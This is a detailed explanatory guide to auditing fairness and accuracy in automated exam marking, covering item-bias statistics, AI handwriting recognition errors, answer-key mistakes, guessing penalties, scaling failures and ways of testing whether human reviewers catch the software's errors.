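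The method then combines the levels into one figure. At each level you multiply the number of correct answers in group A by the number of wrong answers in group B, divide by the number of students at that level, and add up the results. You do the same with group A's wrong answers and group B's correct ones, and divide the first total by the second:

combined odds ratio = 37.51 ÷ 17.51 ≈ 2.14

ETS, the large testing organisation, converts this ratio to a scale on which zero means no difference and a negative number means that the question is harder for group B:

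ETS index = −2.35 × ln(2.14) ≈ −1.8

ETS classes a difference as large if the index is at least 1.5 in either direction and significantly greater than 1. With 300 students in each group, the cricket question only just qualifies. If the school had only the 200 students in the middle row, the index would be the same but too uncertain for the difference to count as large.

The index can't show whether a question is unfair, so a person has to work out why group B finds it harder and whether the reason is part of what the test measures. If a mathematics problem is harder because it requires knowledge of cricket, the author should rewrite it. But if a question in an English grammar test depends on the difference between "a" and "the", it measures what it should, even if speakers of languages without articles find it harder than their total scores would predict. Some flags are due to chance. In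 a test of 60 questions with no real differences between the groups, the index will still differ significantly from zero for about three.

The method uses the test itself to decide which students are equally able, so it can miss a bias that affects every question. If every question were somewhat harder for group B for the same irrelevant reason, group B's total scores would also be too low, and no single question would stand out. The multiple-choice format might have this effect. AERA's *How Test Format May Influence Gender Achievement Gaps on State Standardized Tests* summarises research on this possibility, based on American state tests from 2008–09. A school could look for such an effect by comparing each group's multiple-choice results with the same group's blind-marked written work.

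Schools with small groups of students can pool results over several years only if they reuse questions. Otherwise, they have to rely on people reading the questions in advance. California asked its panels to look for content that might favour some candidates. Reviewers from several backgrounds are useful because someone who grew up with cricket may not notice that a question requires knowledge of the game.

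### Reading handwritten answers

A scanner can miss a faint mark or count one that a student tried to erase. The sensible check is for a person to look at every answer the scanner recorded as blank or double-marked.

Software now also reads students' handwritten answers, where error rates matter more. *Hybrid E-Assessment in Higher Education* (Grabowski and Canz, 2026) describes university exams in which students work out a problem on paper and then enter a capital letter for each result in a table. Of 3,009 handwritten letters, Gemini 3 Flash misread 35, GPT-5 misread 104 and Grok 4.1 Fast misread 334. The error rate therefore ranged from about 1 in 86 to 1 in 9, depending on the model.

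Showing the model the answer key helps it recognise correct answers, but it may then read correct answers where there are none. Grabowski (2026), in *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading*, measured both kinds of error on 61 exams with 3,141 answers:

| Model | Correct answers marked wrong, without key | With key | Wrong answers given credit, without key | With key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 52 | 14 | 1 | 11 |
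| GPT-5.2 | 144 | 27 | 5 | 80 |
| Grok-4.3 | 239 | 39 | 1 | 193 |

Grok gave credit for about a quarter of all wrong answers when it had the answer key. Even the best arrangement, Gemini with the key, would have lowered the grades of three of the 61 students and raised the grades of four.

Grabowski proposes relying on students to correct the remaining errors. Each student would receive their result by email and reply if a mistake had lowered their grade. Grabowski assumes that the three students would complain, but did not test this. Nobody would complain about undeserved credit, which Grabowski regards as lenient at worst. That may be reasonable in a course where everyone can pass, but if the exam ranks applicants for a limited number of places, one student's undeserved mark can deprive another of a place.

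Grabowski and Canz describe a safer routine. The software reads each table twice, once with the key and once without, and a person looks at the pages where the two readings differ. For the 61 exams, this would mean checking dozens of letters, probably about an hour's work. The routine also catches much of the undeserved credit. Since both readings can contain the same mistake, a person should also read a random sample of answers where the readings agree.

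Reading the answers is the only step where something like handwriting can affect a multiple-choice mark. An older recognition program failed on cursive letters and on European forms such as a hooked G, because its training data didn't contain them. Students who learned to write in another country could lose marks this way. The newer models read such letters much better, but Grabowski doesn't compare groups of students; the "fairness" in the title refers to the difference between lost and undeserved marks. A school would need about 2,300 answers from each group, or about 45 of these exams, to detect that one group's answers are misread 2 per cent of the time and another's 1 per cent. It would need more in practice, because one student's unusual G can cause several errors.

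Software can also take a mark from the wrong row, as GPT-5.4-mini sometimes did with scanned medical forms in *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). On an answer sheet, this error could shift a whole series of answers. To catch it, a school can have its software rescore every sheet with the answers moved up or down one row. If a student's score jumps from 9 to 34 out of 40, somebody should look at the sheet. This check also finds students who skipped a line by mistake, and the school can then decide how to mark them.

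### Typed answers missing from the list

Text-entry questions most need a check that the list of accepted answers is complete. In August 2026 Texas gave additional credit to about 27,200 students after subject experts had reviewed typed answers in its state reading tests, The Texas Tribune reported. In the state's example, the experts might decide to accept "ferst" for a question whose answer is "first". The corrections affected about 1.7 per cent of more than 1.6 million tests, lowered no student's score, and raised the official ratings of nine schools and five districts.

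The software had applied its list of accepted answers without error, so checking each answer against the list again would have changed nothing. The experts had to reconsider the list itself. Whether "ferst" deserves the mark depends on what the question measures. It is wrong in a spelling test, but a student who types it in a reading comprehension test has evidently understood the passage. Students with dyslexia and those still learning English lose the most marks if the list is too strict, even though the software treats every "ferst" the same way.

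Expert reviewers can judge each distinct answer once instead of reading every student's. The software can list the answers that earned no credit, with the number of students who typed each one. Suppose 10,000 students typed 400 different answers that earned nothing. Reading the 50 most common would probably settle most of the lost marks, but it would favour students who make common mistakes. Only one student may have typed "furrst", so that answer would be missed. Reading all 400 short answers takes less than an hour, so reviewers can avoid this by agreeing on a rule, for example that any recognisable spelling of "first" counts, and applying it to the whole list.

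### Penalties for wrong answers

Some exams take marks off for wrong answers to discourage guessing. With five options, a common rule gives 1 mark for a right answer, −¼ for a wrong one and 0 for a blank. Someone who guesses blindly is right one time in five and gains nothing on average:

1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0

But students rarely know nothing at all. If a student can rule out two of the five options, a guess among the other three is worth:

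1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 of a mark

A cautious student who leaves 12 such questions blank scores 2 marks lower on average than an equally knowledgeable student who guesses. The software marks both correctly, but if one group is more cautious than another, the scoring rule creates a gap between their marks.

The strongest evidence that this happens comes from Chile, which removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national university entrance exam. Before the change, women skipped many more questions than men. *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (2020) reports that the reform reduced this gap. The reform also narrowed the gender gap in results, mainly among high-scoring students and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. The finding is more persuasive than a laboratory result because it comes from a real, high-stakes exam, though a comparison over time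 can't entirely exclude the effects of other changes.

An accident at one Chilean school, while the penalty still applied elsewhere, also suggests that penalties for wrong answers discourage guessing. CRUCH's *Liceo de San Bernardo*, a notice from the council of Chilean university rectors, reports that 439 students had received instructions saying they would lose no marks for wrong answers in the language test. They left significantly fewer questions blank than other students. The council decided to score their tests without the penalty because applying it would have punished them for following the instructions.

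Rewarding blanks has much the same effect as penalising errors. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, analysed about 10,000 mathematics tests in which wrong answers earned nothing and a blank earned a point on only half the questions. When blanks earned a point, female participants left more questions blank than male participants did, which lowered their scores and rankings.

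Other studies found little or no harm to women. In *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, more than 500 students at a Spanish university took an economics exam in which the researchers randomly varied which questions carried a penalty. Women did better than men on both kinds of question, and by more on those with a penalty. Akyol, Key and Krishna, in *Hit or Miss*, estimate that women taking Turkey's university entrance exam were more risk-averse than men, but that this changed their scores only slightly. They defend penalties because less guessing makes scores considerably more accurate. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, also about Turkey, finds that the gap in skipped questions reverses in literature, a subject women are more likely than men to consider themselves good at.

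So the effect seems to depend on the subject and on the students, and a school can't assume the Chilean result applies to its own test. It can check by comparing how many questions each group leaves blank, among students with similar numbers of right answers. If one group leaves more blank, the simplest remedy is to drop the penalty and tell everyone to answer every question. A school that keeps the penalty should at least explain to students that guessing will raise their score on average once they can rule out an option.

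### Scores, scales and pass marks

In 2000 Minnesota gave more than 47,000 students wrong scores in a mathematics test, and wrongly told 7,930 of them that they had failed. Bowman (2000), in *Minn. Extends Testing Contract Despite Scoring Mistakes*, reports that 54 of those 7,930 were in their final year and didn't receive their diplomas. The error was discovered only because a father asked to see the test his daughter had failed. Bowman doesn't say what caused it. The testing company said the state's education department was partly to blame, because it had been slow to answer the father and had no quality controls of its own.

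An easy check would be to have a subject expert take each version of the test, then send the answer sheet through the whole system, from scanner to final grade. If the expert doesn't get full marks, either the system has a fault or the expert made a mistake, and both are easy to trace with one sheet. The expert must answer from the questions, not the key, because a sheet filled in from a wrong key would also get full marks.

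That wouldn't find every error in scaling, the conversion of right answers into a score that means the same from year to year. Large testing programmes scale scores using item parameters, numbers that describe how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. In 2024 Mississippi's contractor used faulty item parameters, which led to wrong thresholds between achievement levels. The state noticed an unexpected dip in results but found nothing to confirm an error, according to Our Tupelo. The school districts had better evidence because they had tested the same students throughout the year and could see that individual results didn't fit the earlier ones. The state confirmed the error about two weeks after sending out the data. Twelve students became eligible to graduate after the contractor corrected the scores.

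A scaling error can hurt some groups more than others even when everyone's score is calculated with the same formula. In *More Errors Are Seen In the Scoring of Tests, Boston Researchers Say*, Galley (2003) describes a 1999 programming error that gave about 250,000 students in six American states wrong percentile ranks, which show how a student compares with others. The ranks were too low for weak students and too high for strong ones. Groups with more low-scoring students therefore lost more on average, and the gaps between groups looked wider than they were. A statistician in Tennessee's education department noticed that two-thirds of the state's scores had fallen and asked the testing company to check.

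In both cases, people found the error by comparing results with what they already knew about the students. A school could do the same on a small scale by asking each teacher, before results are released, to look through their own students' results and report the ones that surprise them most. Teachers' expectations may be biased, so a surprising result should lead only to a check of the scoring, never directly to a different mark.

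People use their judgement to set the pass mark. For California's bar exam, a panel of lawyers and law teachers estimated how a minimally competent lawyer would do on each of the 200 questions. The exam platform had crashed or frozen for many candidates, so the State Bar adjusted the scoring, which raised the pass rate from about 36 to about 65 per cent. At the Lectern's *February bar exam passing score lowered* reports that the state's Supreme Court lowered the score needed to pass and ordered a return to the national multiple-choice questions. A lower pass mark helps candidates who narrowly missed the original one, whether or not the faults affected them, but it doesn't help those who lost so many marks to a crash that they still fall short.

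### When a model decides which answer is right

If a language model produces the answer key instead of only reading letters from a page, a mistake in the key affects every student. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found such mistakes in a widely used set of test questions for AI systems. The set's developers had used a language model to expand the options from four to ten. The correct answer to one calculus problem was 209.1 metres, but after the expansion the key pointed to 198.7. On other questions, a new option was as defensible as the official answer. A school that lets a model add or reorder options should therefore have somebody solve the final version of each question and check the letter in the key.

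As with essays, the teacher should write an answer key before seeing the model's and then compare the two, because a teacher who only reads the model's key may accept a plausible wrong answer.

A model can also work without any key, solving the question again each time it marks a student's answer. The closest evidence on how often this goes wrong comes from *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), in which a model gave feedback on students' answers in statistics exams. About 7 per cent of its comments contained an error, with a rate of about 3 per cent for correct answers and 11 per cent for incorrect ones. Some of these errors were single wrong words, so fewer than 7 per cent would have led to a wrong mark, but in some cases the model rejected a correct answer. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. In the study of handwritten exams described earlier, an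 AI agent and the teacher agreed on 99 of 100 multiple-choice answers.

Even with a low error rate, solving each question afresh for every student gives up the main advantage of a fixed key. Suppose 200 students answer 40 questions and the model is wrong 2 per cent of the time. If it writes a key once, about one question will have a wrong answer in the key, and nearly all students who know the right answer will lose a mark. But item analysis will probably reveal the error, and one correction fixes every score. If the model solves each question separately for each student, there will be about 160 wrong marks, or about four per question. Item analysis would hardly detect them, and two students who chose the same option could get different marks.

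If the model also receives the student's name or handwritten notes with the answer, these could affect the mark, and a person would have to check individual marks again, as with essays. It is much easier to have the model solve each question once before the test, have a teacher decide the final answer key, and mark the answers with a program that only compares letters.

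## How to test whether the oversight works

The override rate, the share of automated marks that reviewers change, doesn't show how well they catch mistakes. Suppose reviewers change 3 per cent of 1,000 marks, and all 30 changes correct mistakes. If the software made 30 mistakes, they caught every one, but if it made 200, they missed 170. A low rate can therefore mean that the software is accurate or that reviewers are inattentive. A high rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful, because they may be changing marks that were right.

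In multiple-choice marking, perfect agreement between initial and final marks is weak evidence that the marks are correct. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016) analysed data from four exam boards that included 54.5 million answers marked by computer. The initial and final marks for these answers never differed. A wrong answer key would produce the same agreement, because both marks would come from it.

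Asking reviewers how well they do their job isn't enough to test the oversight. In *Survey of examiners 2022* (Ikurior, Stringer and Keys, 2023), 97 per cent of markers were confident that they marked accurately and reliably. Most may be right, but a careless marker could easily give the same answer.

Inspectors could use a checklist, with items such as whether reviewers have had training and whether the system has a stop button. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that a system could pass such a checklist even if its oversight is ineffective. As an alternative, they describe giving reviewers faulty output and observing whether they notice it and override it correctly.

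### Planting wrong marks

A seeded script is a script with a known wrong mark, placed among ordinary ones to see whether reviewers correct it. To make one, experts agree what mark a real script deserves. The department then attaches a wrong automated mark and sends the script to a reviewer on the usual screen. Afterwards it removes the planted mark so no student receives it.

The department has to decide in advance what counts as a correction, for example a final mark within one point of the experts'. A reviewer who raises a 9 to 11 when the essay deserves 14 has overridden the automated mark, but the new mark is still wrong.

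Suppose reviewers correct 60 of 100 seeded errors. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their true correction rate is about 50 to 69 per cent. If they corrected 12 of 20 instead, the interval would be 39 to 78 per cent, too wide to distinguish a poor review from a fairly good one. The correction rate also helps to interpret the override rate. If reviewers correct about 60 per cent of errors and change 3 per cent of real marks, the software is probably wrong about 5 per cent of the time, or less if some of the changes were unnecessary.

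This test works only if the seeded errors resemble the software's real mistakes. Anyone would notice an excellent essay marked zero. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) describes more realistic errors. Independent reviewers checked an AI system's evaluations of 3,851 answers and judged 10.67 per cent of them incorrect. Apart from misreading handwriting, the system mostly deducted too many marks for valid methods that the rubric didn't list, or was too lenient with wrong reasoning that followed the expected steps.

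A department can also plant faults in the work itself and let the software produce the wrong mark. Alexander inserted seven faults into copies of a data science project and had seven models grade each copy three times. The unchanged project averaged 95 per cent, a copy with a wrong main finding in the headline averaged 92, and one that named the wrong data source averaged 93. Only fabricated data lowered the mark substantially. A project that keeps a high mark despite a serious fault makes a good test case, because the software really makes that mistake.

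### Results by direction and by group

An overall correction rate can hide an unfair pattern. Here are the same 60 corrections, split by the direction of the error and the student's group:

| Planted mark | Group A corrected | Group B corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 19 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| Too high | 14 of 25 | 16 of 25 |

Reviewers corrected 76 per cent of group A's marks that were too low, but only 44 per cent of group B's. If the software is equally harsh to both groups, this review would leave group B worse off. But with 25 seeds in each cell, the true difference could be from about 5 to 53 percentage points. To detect a difference of 15 points reliably, the department would need about 170 seeds that are too low from each group.

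The scripts may also differ, since group B's errors could be harder to spot. If reviewers can see names, the department can rule this out by sending the same script with the same wrong mark to different reviewers under different names. Any consistent difference in corrections between the names is then differential treatment. If names are hidden, only the work can influence the reviewer, so the seeded scripts have to come from real students in each group.

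### How exam boards use seeds

The exam boards that Rhead and colleagues studied have long monitored human markers in a similar way. Senior examiners choose real answers and agree a "definitive" mark for each. The on-screen marking system then mixes these answers, called seeds, into an examiner's work, where they typically make up about 5 per cent of the total. The examiner doesn't know which answers are seeds and marks them without seeing any earlier mark. If the examiner's mark differs from the definitive mark by more than a set tolerance, the board may give guidance, retrain the examiner or stop them from marking. The student receives the definitive mark.

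These seeds test whether someone can mark accurately, so they suit a department whose markers work blind. If reviewers see the machine's mark, the department has to show them a wrong one to find out whether they defer to the machine.

The boards' data also show why the direction of errors matters. In physics in 2015, examiners marked about 2.2 million seeds and matched the definitive mark on 95 per cent of them. They were too severe on 59,683 and too lenient on 56,758, so their errors nearly balanced.

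Judging one examiner takes many seeds. According to *Inside assessment* (2019), from the exam board AQA, a board needs 19 to 42 seeds to detect inconsistent marking with 80 per cent assurance on a question worth 8 to 12 marks, and 42 to 96 for 99 per cent assurance. When AQA applied its method to ten markers and six questions, 12 of the 60 marker-question combinations had too few seeds even for 80 per cent assurance.

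### What monitoring achieves

The best evidence that monitoring can improve marking comes from two experiments in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* (Attali, 2020). Newly trained raters who received immediate feedback on about a quarter of the responses marked more accurately than raters who received none.

Feedback may help experienced examiners too, but the evidence is weaker. In *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* (Sykes, Novaković and colleagues, 2009), 33 GCSE examiners marked 100 answers to an English question worth 30 marks. Their average error fell from 2.43 marks to 2.02 after the first feedback and to 1.75 in the next batch, then rose slightly to 1.88. Examiners who received feedback three times did no better than those who received it once. Every group received some feedback, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

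Monitoring doesn't improve the marks of scripts that nobody checks. Pinot de Moira (2010), in *Identifying Errant Markers*, simulated two monitoring systems and concluded that checking a sample of scripts has little direct effect on reliability. Checking a sample is mainly useful for identifying markers who need retraining. Having pairs of examiners mark the same scripts did this better than seeding, in which scripts with agreed marks are mixed in with the ones an examiner is marking.

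Seeding does not make marking uniform either. Rhead and colleagues updated *Marking consistency metrics* with data from 2017 and found that consistency had neither improved nor worsened since 2013. A student's chance of receiving the definitive grade for a whole qualification ranged from 96 per cent in one mathematics qualification to 52 per cent in an English language and literature qualification. Matching the definitive grade is a strict standard, since more than one mark can be legitimate for an essay.

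None of these studies tested people who were reviewing machine marks, or measured whether monitoring narrowed a gap between groups.

### Corrected errors and new ones

Williamson recommends monitoring how well the human and AI parts of a marking process work together. The human oversight framework *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes risks from human intervention among those that oversight should reduce. A department therefore has to count the marks that reviewers change for the worse as well as those they correct.

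Suppose 500 of 10,000 automated marks are wrong. Reviewers who correct 60 per cent of these errors leave 200. If they also wrongly change 1 per cent of the 9,500 correct marks, they add 95 new errors, so 295 marks are wrong after the review, down from 500. If they wrongly changed more than about 3.2 per cent of the correct marks, the review would add more errors than it removed.

The same reviewers become less useful as the software improves:

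| Wrong before review | Corrected (60%) | Spoiled (1% of correct marks) | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 95 | 295 |
| 200 | 120 | 98 | 178 |
| 100 | 60 | 99 | 139 |

With these reviewers, review stops reducing the number of errors once fewer than about 164 of the 10,000 marks are wrong. A department that updates its software should therefore repeat the calculation, even if its reviewers haven't changed.

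To measure how often reviewers spoil correct marks, the department could plant scripts that are already marked correctly. But even if reviewers spoiled none of them, it would need about 300 to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 per cent. Having experts re-mark a random sample of the marks they change takes less work. In the first example, reviewers changed 395 marks, 95 of them mistakenly. If experts checked 100 of those changes and found 24 mistakes, the department could estimate that reviewers had spoiled between 66 and 131 marks in total.

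Counting errors gives a one-point mistake the same weight as a six-point one, so the department should also add up the sizes of the errors before and after review. It should do both calculations for each group, since review can reduce errors overall while most of those that remain still affect the same students.

### A trial of whether review reduces prejudice

Planting errors shows whether reviewers correct them. To find out whether review reduces unfairness in its actual marks, a school can compare no review, review with the machine's mark shown, and blind marking.

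For example, several schools could pool 300 scripts, choosing 150 at random from each of two groups. Each script gets a mark from the machine, a mark from a reviewer who saw the machine's mark, and a mark from another reviewer who didn't. A computer randomly assigns the scripts to reviewers and sets whether each reviewer starts with or without the machine's marks. An expert panel then marks all the scripts without seeing names or any earlier marks.

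The schools then compare each group's average error under the three arrangements, using the panel's marks as the reference. The results might look like this, with marks out of 20:

| Arrangement | Average error, group A | Average error, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | −0.2 | −1.4 | 1.2 |
| Machine's mark shown | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| Blind marking | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Suppose reviewers' marks differ from the machine's with a standard deviation of 1.2 marks in ordinary review, where they see its mark, and 2.4 in blind marking, where they don't. Ordinary review then narrowed the gap by 0.3 marks (confidence interval from almost nothing to about 0.6), and blind marking narrowed it by 1.0 (about 0.5 to 1.5). These schools should switch to blind marking.

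If ordinary review removed most of the gap and left fewer errors overall, the schools should keep it. If neither kind of review narrowed the gap, they should drop review as a remedy for prejudice and mark without the software until they have fixed it or retrained the reviewers. If the machine's marks showed no gap to begin with, review would have to correct enough other errors to be worth the reviewers' time. If the intervals were too wide to tell, the schools would need more scripts, and shouldn't report that review has no effect.

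The schools should write these rules down before the trial, including how small a gap they would accept. Langer and colleagues warn that in hindsight, people could justify any form of oversight as the best possible one. They also note that fairness has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once, so the schools have to choose their measure of fairness in advance too.

Several competent markers working independently make a reasonable panel, even if none is a leading expert. Benton (2019), in *Which is better: one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers?*, compared two ways of marking 10,786 seeded scripts. The average mark from at least five ordinary examiners predicted students' other results slightly better than the most senior examiner's definitive mark, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.76. Discussion doesn't remove every mistake, though. In *Bridging Qualitative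 Rubrics and AI* (2026), a study of engineering marking, 7.5 per cent of the apparent grading mistakes turned out to be the researchers' own, even after they had met to agree on the marks.

The arrangements being compared also have to stay separate. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) planned to compare raters who received feedback with a control group, but this failed, probably because the team leaders who passed on the feedback had contaminated the comparison. In *Rater accuracy and training group effects in Expert- and Supervisor-based monitoring systems*, a study of 567 raters in 110 teams, accuracy depended partly on the team in which a rater trained. If one team did all the blind marking, the effect of its training could be mistaken for an effect of blind marking. Having every reviewer work under both arrangements avoids this,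 but reviewers shouldn't discuss scripts until the trial is over.

Schools can run the trial on last year's scripts so that it doesn't affect any student's result. Reviewers may be more careful than usual because they know they are in a trial, so schools should also include seeded scripts in live marking to check whether reviewers stay as careful.

### Records and warning signs

For every script, the department should record the machine's first mark, the final mark, the time the reviewer spent, the reason for the decision and a code for the reviewer. Without the first mark, nobody can later work out what the review changed. The department should also record the software version and whether the reviewer saw the machine's mark before giving their own.

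Some patterns in these records deserve a closer look:

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in less time than it takes to read the script | The reviewer read it earlier or on paper | Ask, then send seeds |
| No overrides in a long run of scripts | The software marked them well | Correction rate on seeds |
| Nearly all overrides raise marks | The software is too harsh | Panel marks for a sample of overrides |
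| Many overrides just below the pass mark | Reviewers look harder at borderline work | Whether they look as hard just above it |
| The same reason on every script | One fault recurs | Whether the reason fits the script |
| Fewer overrides for one group | The software marks that group better | Seeds from each group |

Some of these patterns occur by chance. If reviewers normally change 4 per cent of marks, a reviewer who handles 50 scripts has about a 13 per cent chance of changing none, and one who handles 200 has about a 0.03 per cent chance. The department should also watch for marks that bunch together over time, because the raters in Hoskens and Wilson's study drifted towards the average as marking went on.

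### Cost, and reviewers who recognise seeds

Adding 50 seeds to 1,000 scripts adds nearly seven hours to the reviewers' work if each script takes eight minutes, and three experts need 20 hours in total to agree the marks. The trial takes much more staff time, about 80 hours for the two sets of reviews and 120 for a panel of three. Because every script goes through all three arrangements, the panel's mark cancels out when the schools calculate how much review changed the gap. They could have the panel mark only a random third of the scripts if they accept a rougher estimate of how much unfairness remains.

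Langer and colleagues acknowledge that tests like these need expertise and could burden small organisations, and suggest using them where a checklist leaves doubt. A small department can start with seeds made from scripts that several people have already marked for training. Some marking software has seeding built in. Janison, for example, lets an administrator set the tolerance and how often a seed appears.

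If seeds appear at regular intervals, however, a reviewer who realises that every tenth script is a test can relax for the other nine. Rhead and colleagues also note that examiners may remember a seed, or the feedback they received on it, which makes their marking look more consistent than it is. Results also look better if a board picks only answers that are easy to mark. A department should therefore place seeds at random, use each one only once per reviewer, and include weak, average and excellent work.

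Experts can re-mark a random sample of ordinary scripts after review to check whether reviewers recognise which errors were planted. If reviewers correct 80 per cent of planted errors but far fewer of the real ones, either they recognise the planted errors or those errors are too easy to spot. The check is slow because, if 5 per cent of marks are wrong, experts must re-mark 200 scripts to find about ten errors.

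Reviewers may resent secret tests. The department can tell them that some scripts are tests, without saying which ones, and use the first poor result for retraining.

### Limits on group data

The EU's 2026 change to the AI Act lets schools use data such as ethnicity to check for bias only where this is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, an organisation must consider non-sensitive or synthetic data first, replace names with codes, control who has access, limit sharing and delete the data in good time. The change doesn't require schools to test their marks for bias.

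This gives schools a reason to begin with seeds under invented names, which require no data about any real student's ethnicity. But such seeds can't show how the software treats the writing of real groups. If a school needs ethnicity data for that, one person who takes no part in the marking can keep the list that links script numbers to groups, calculate the averages and then delete the list. Reviewers don't need to see it. The school shouldn't publish results for very small groups, because an average for three students can reveal a lot about each of them.
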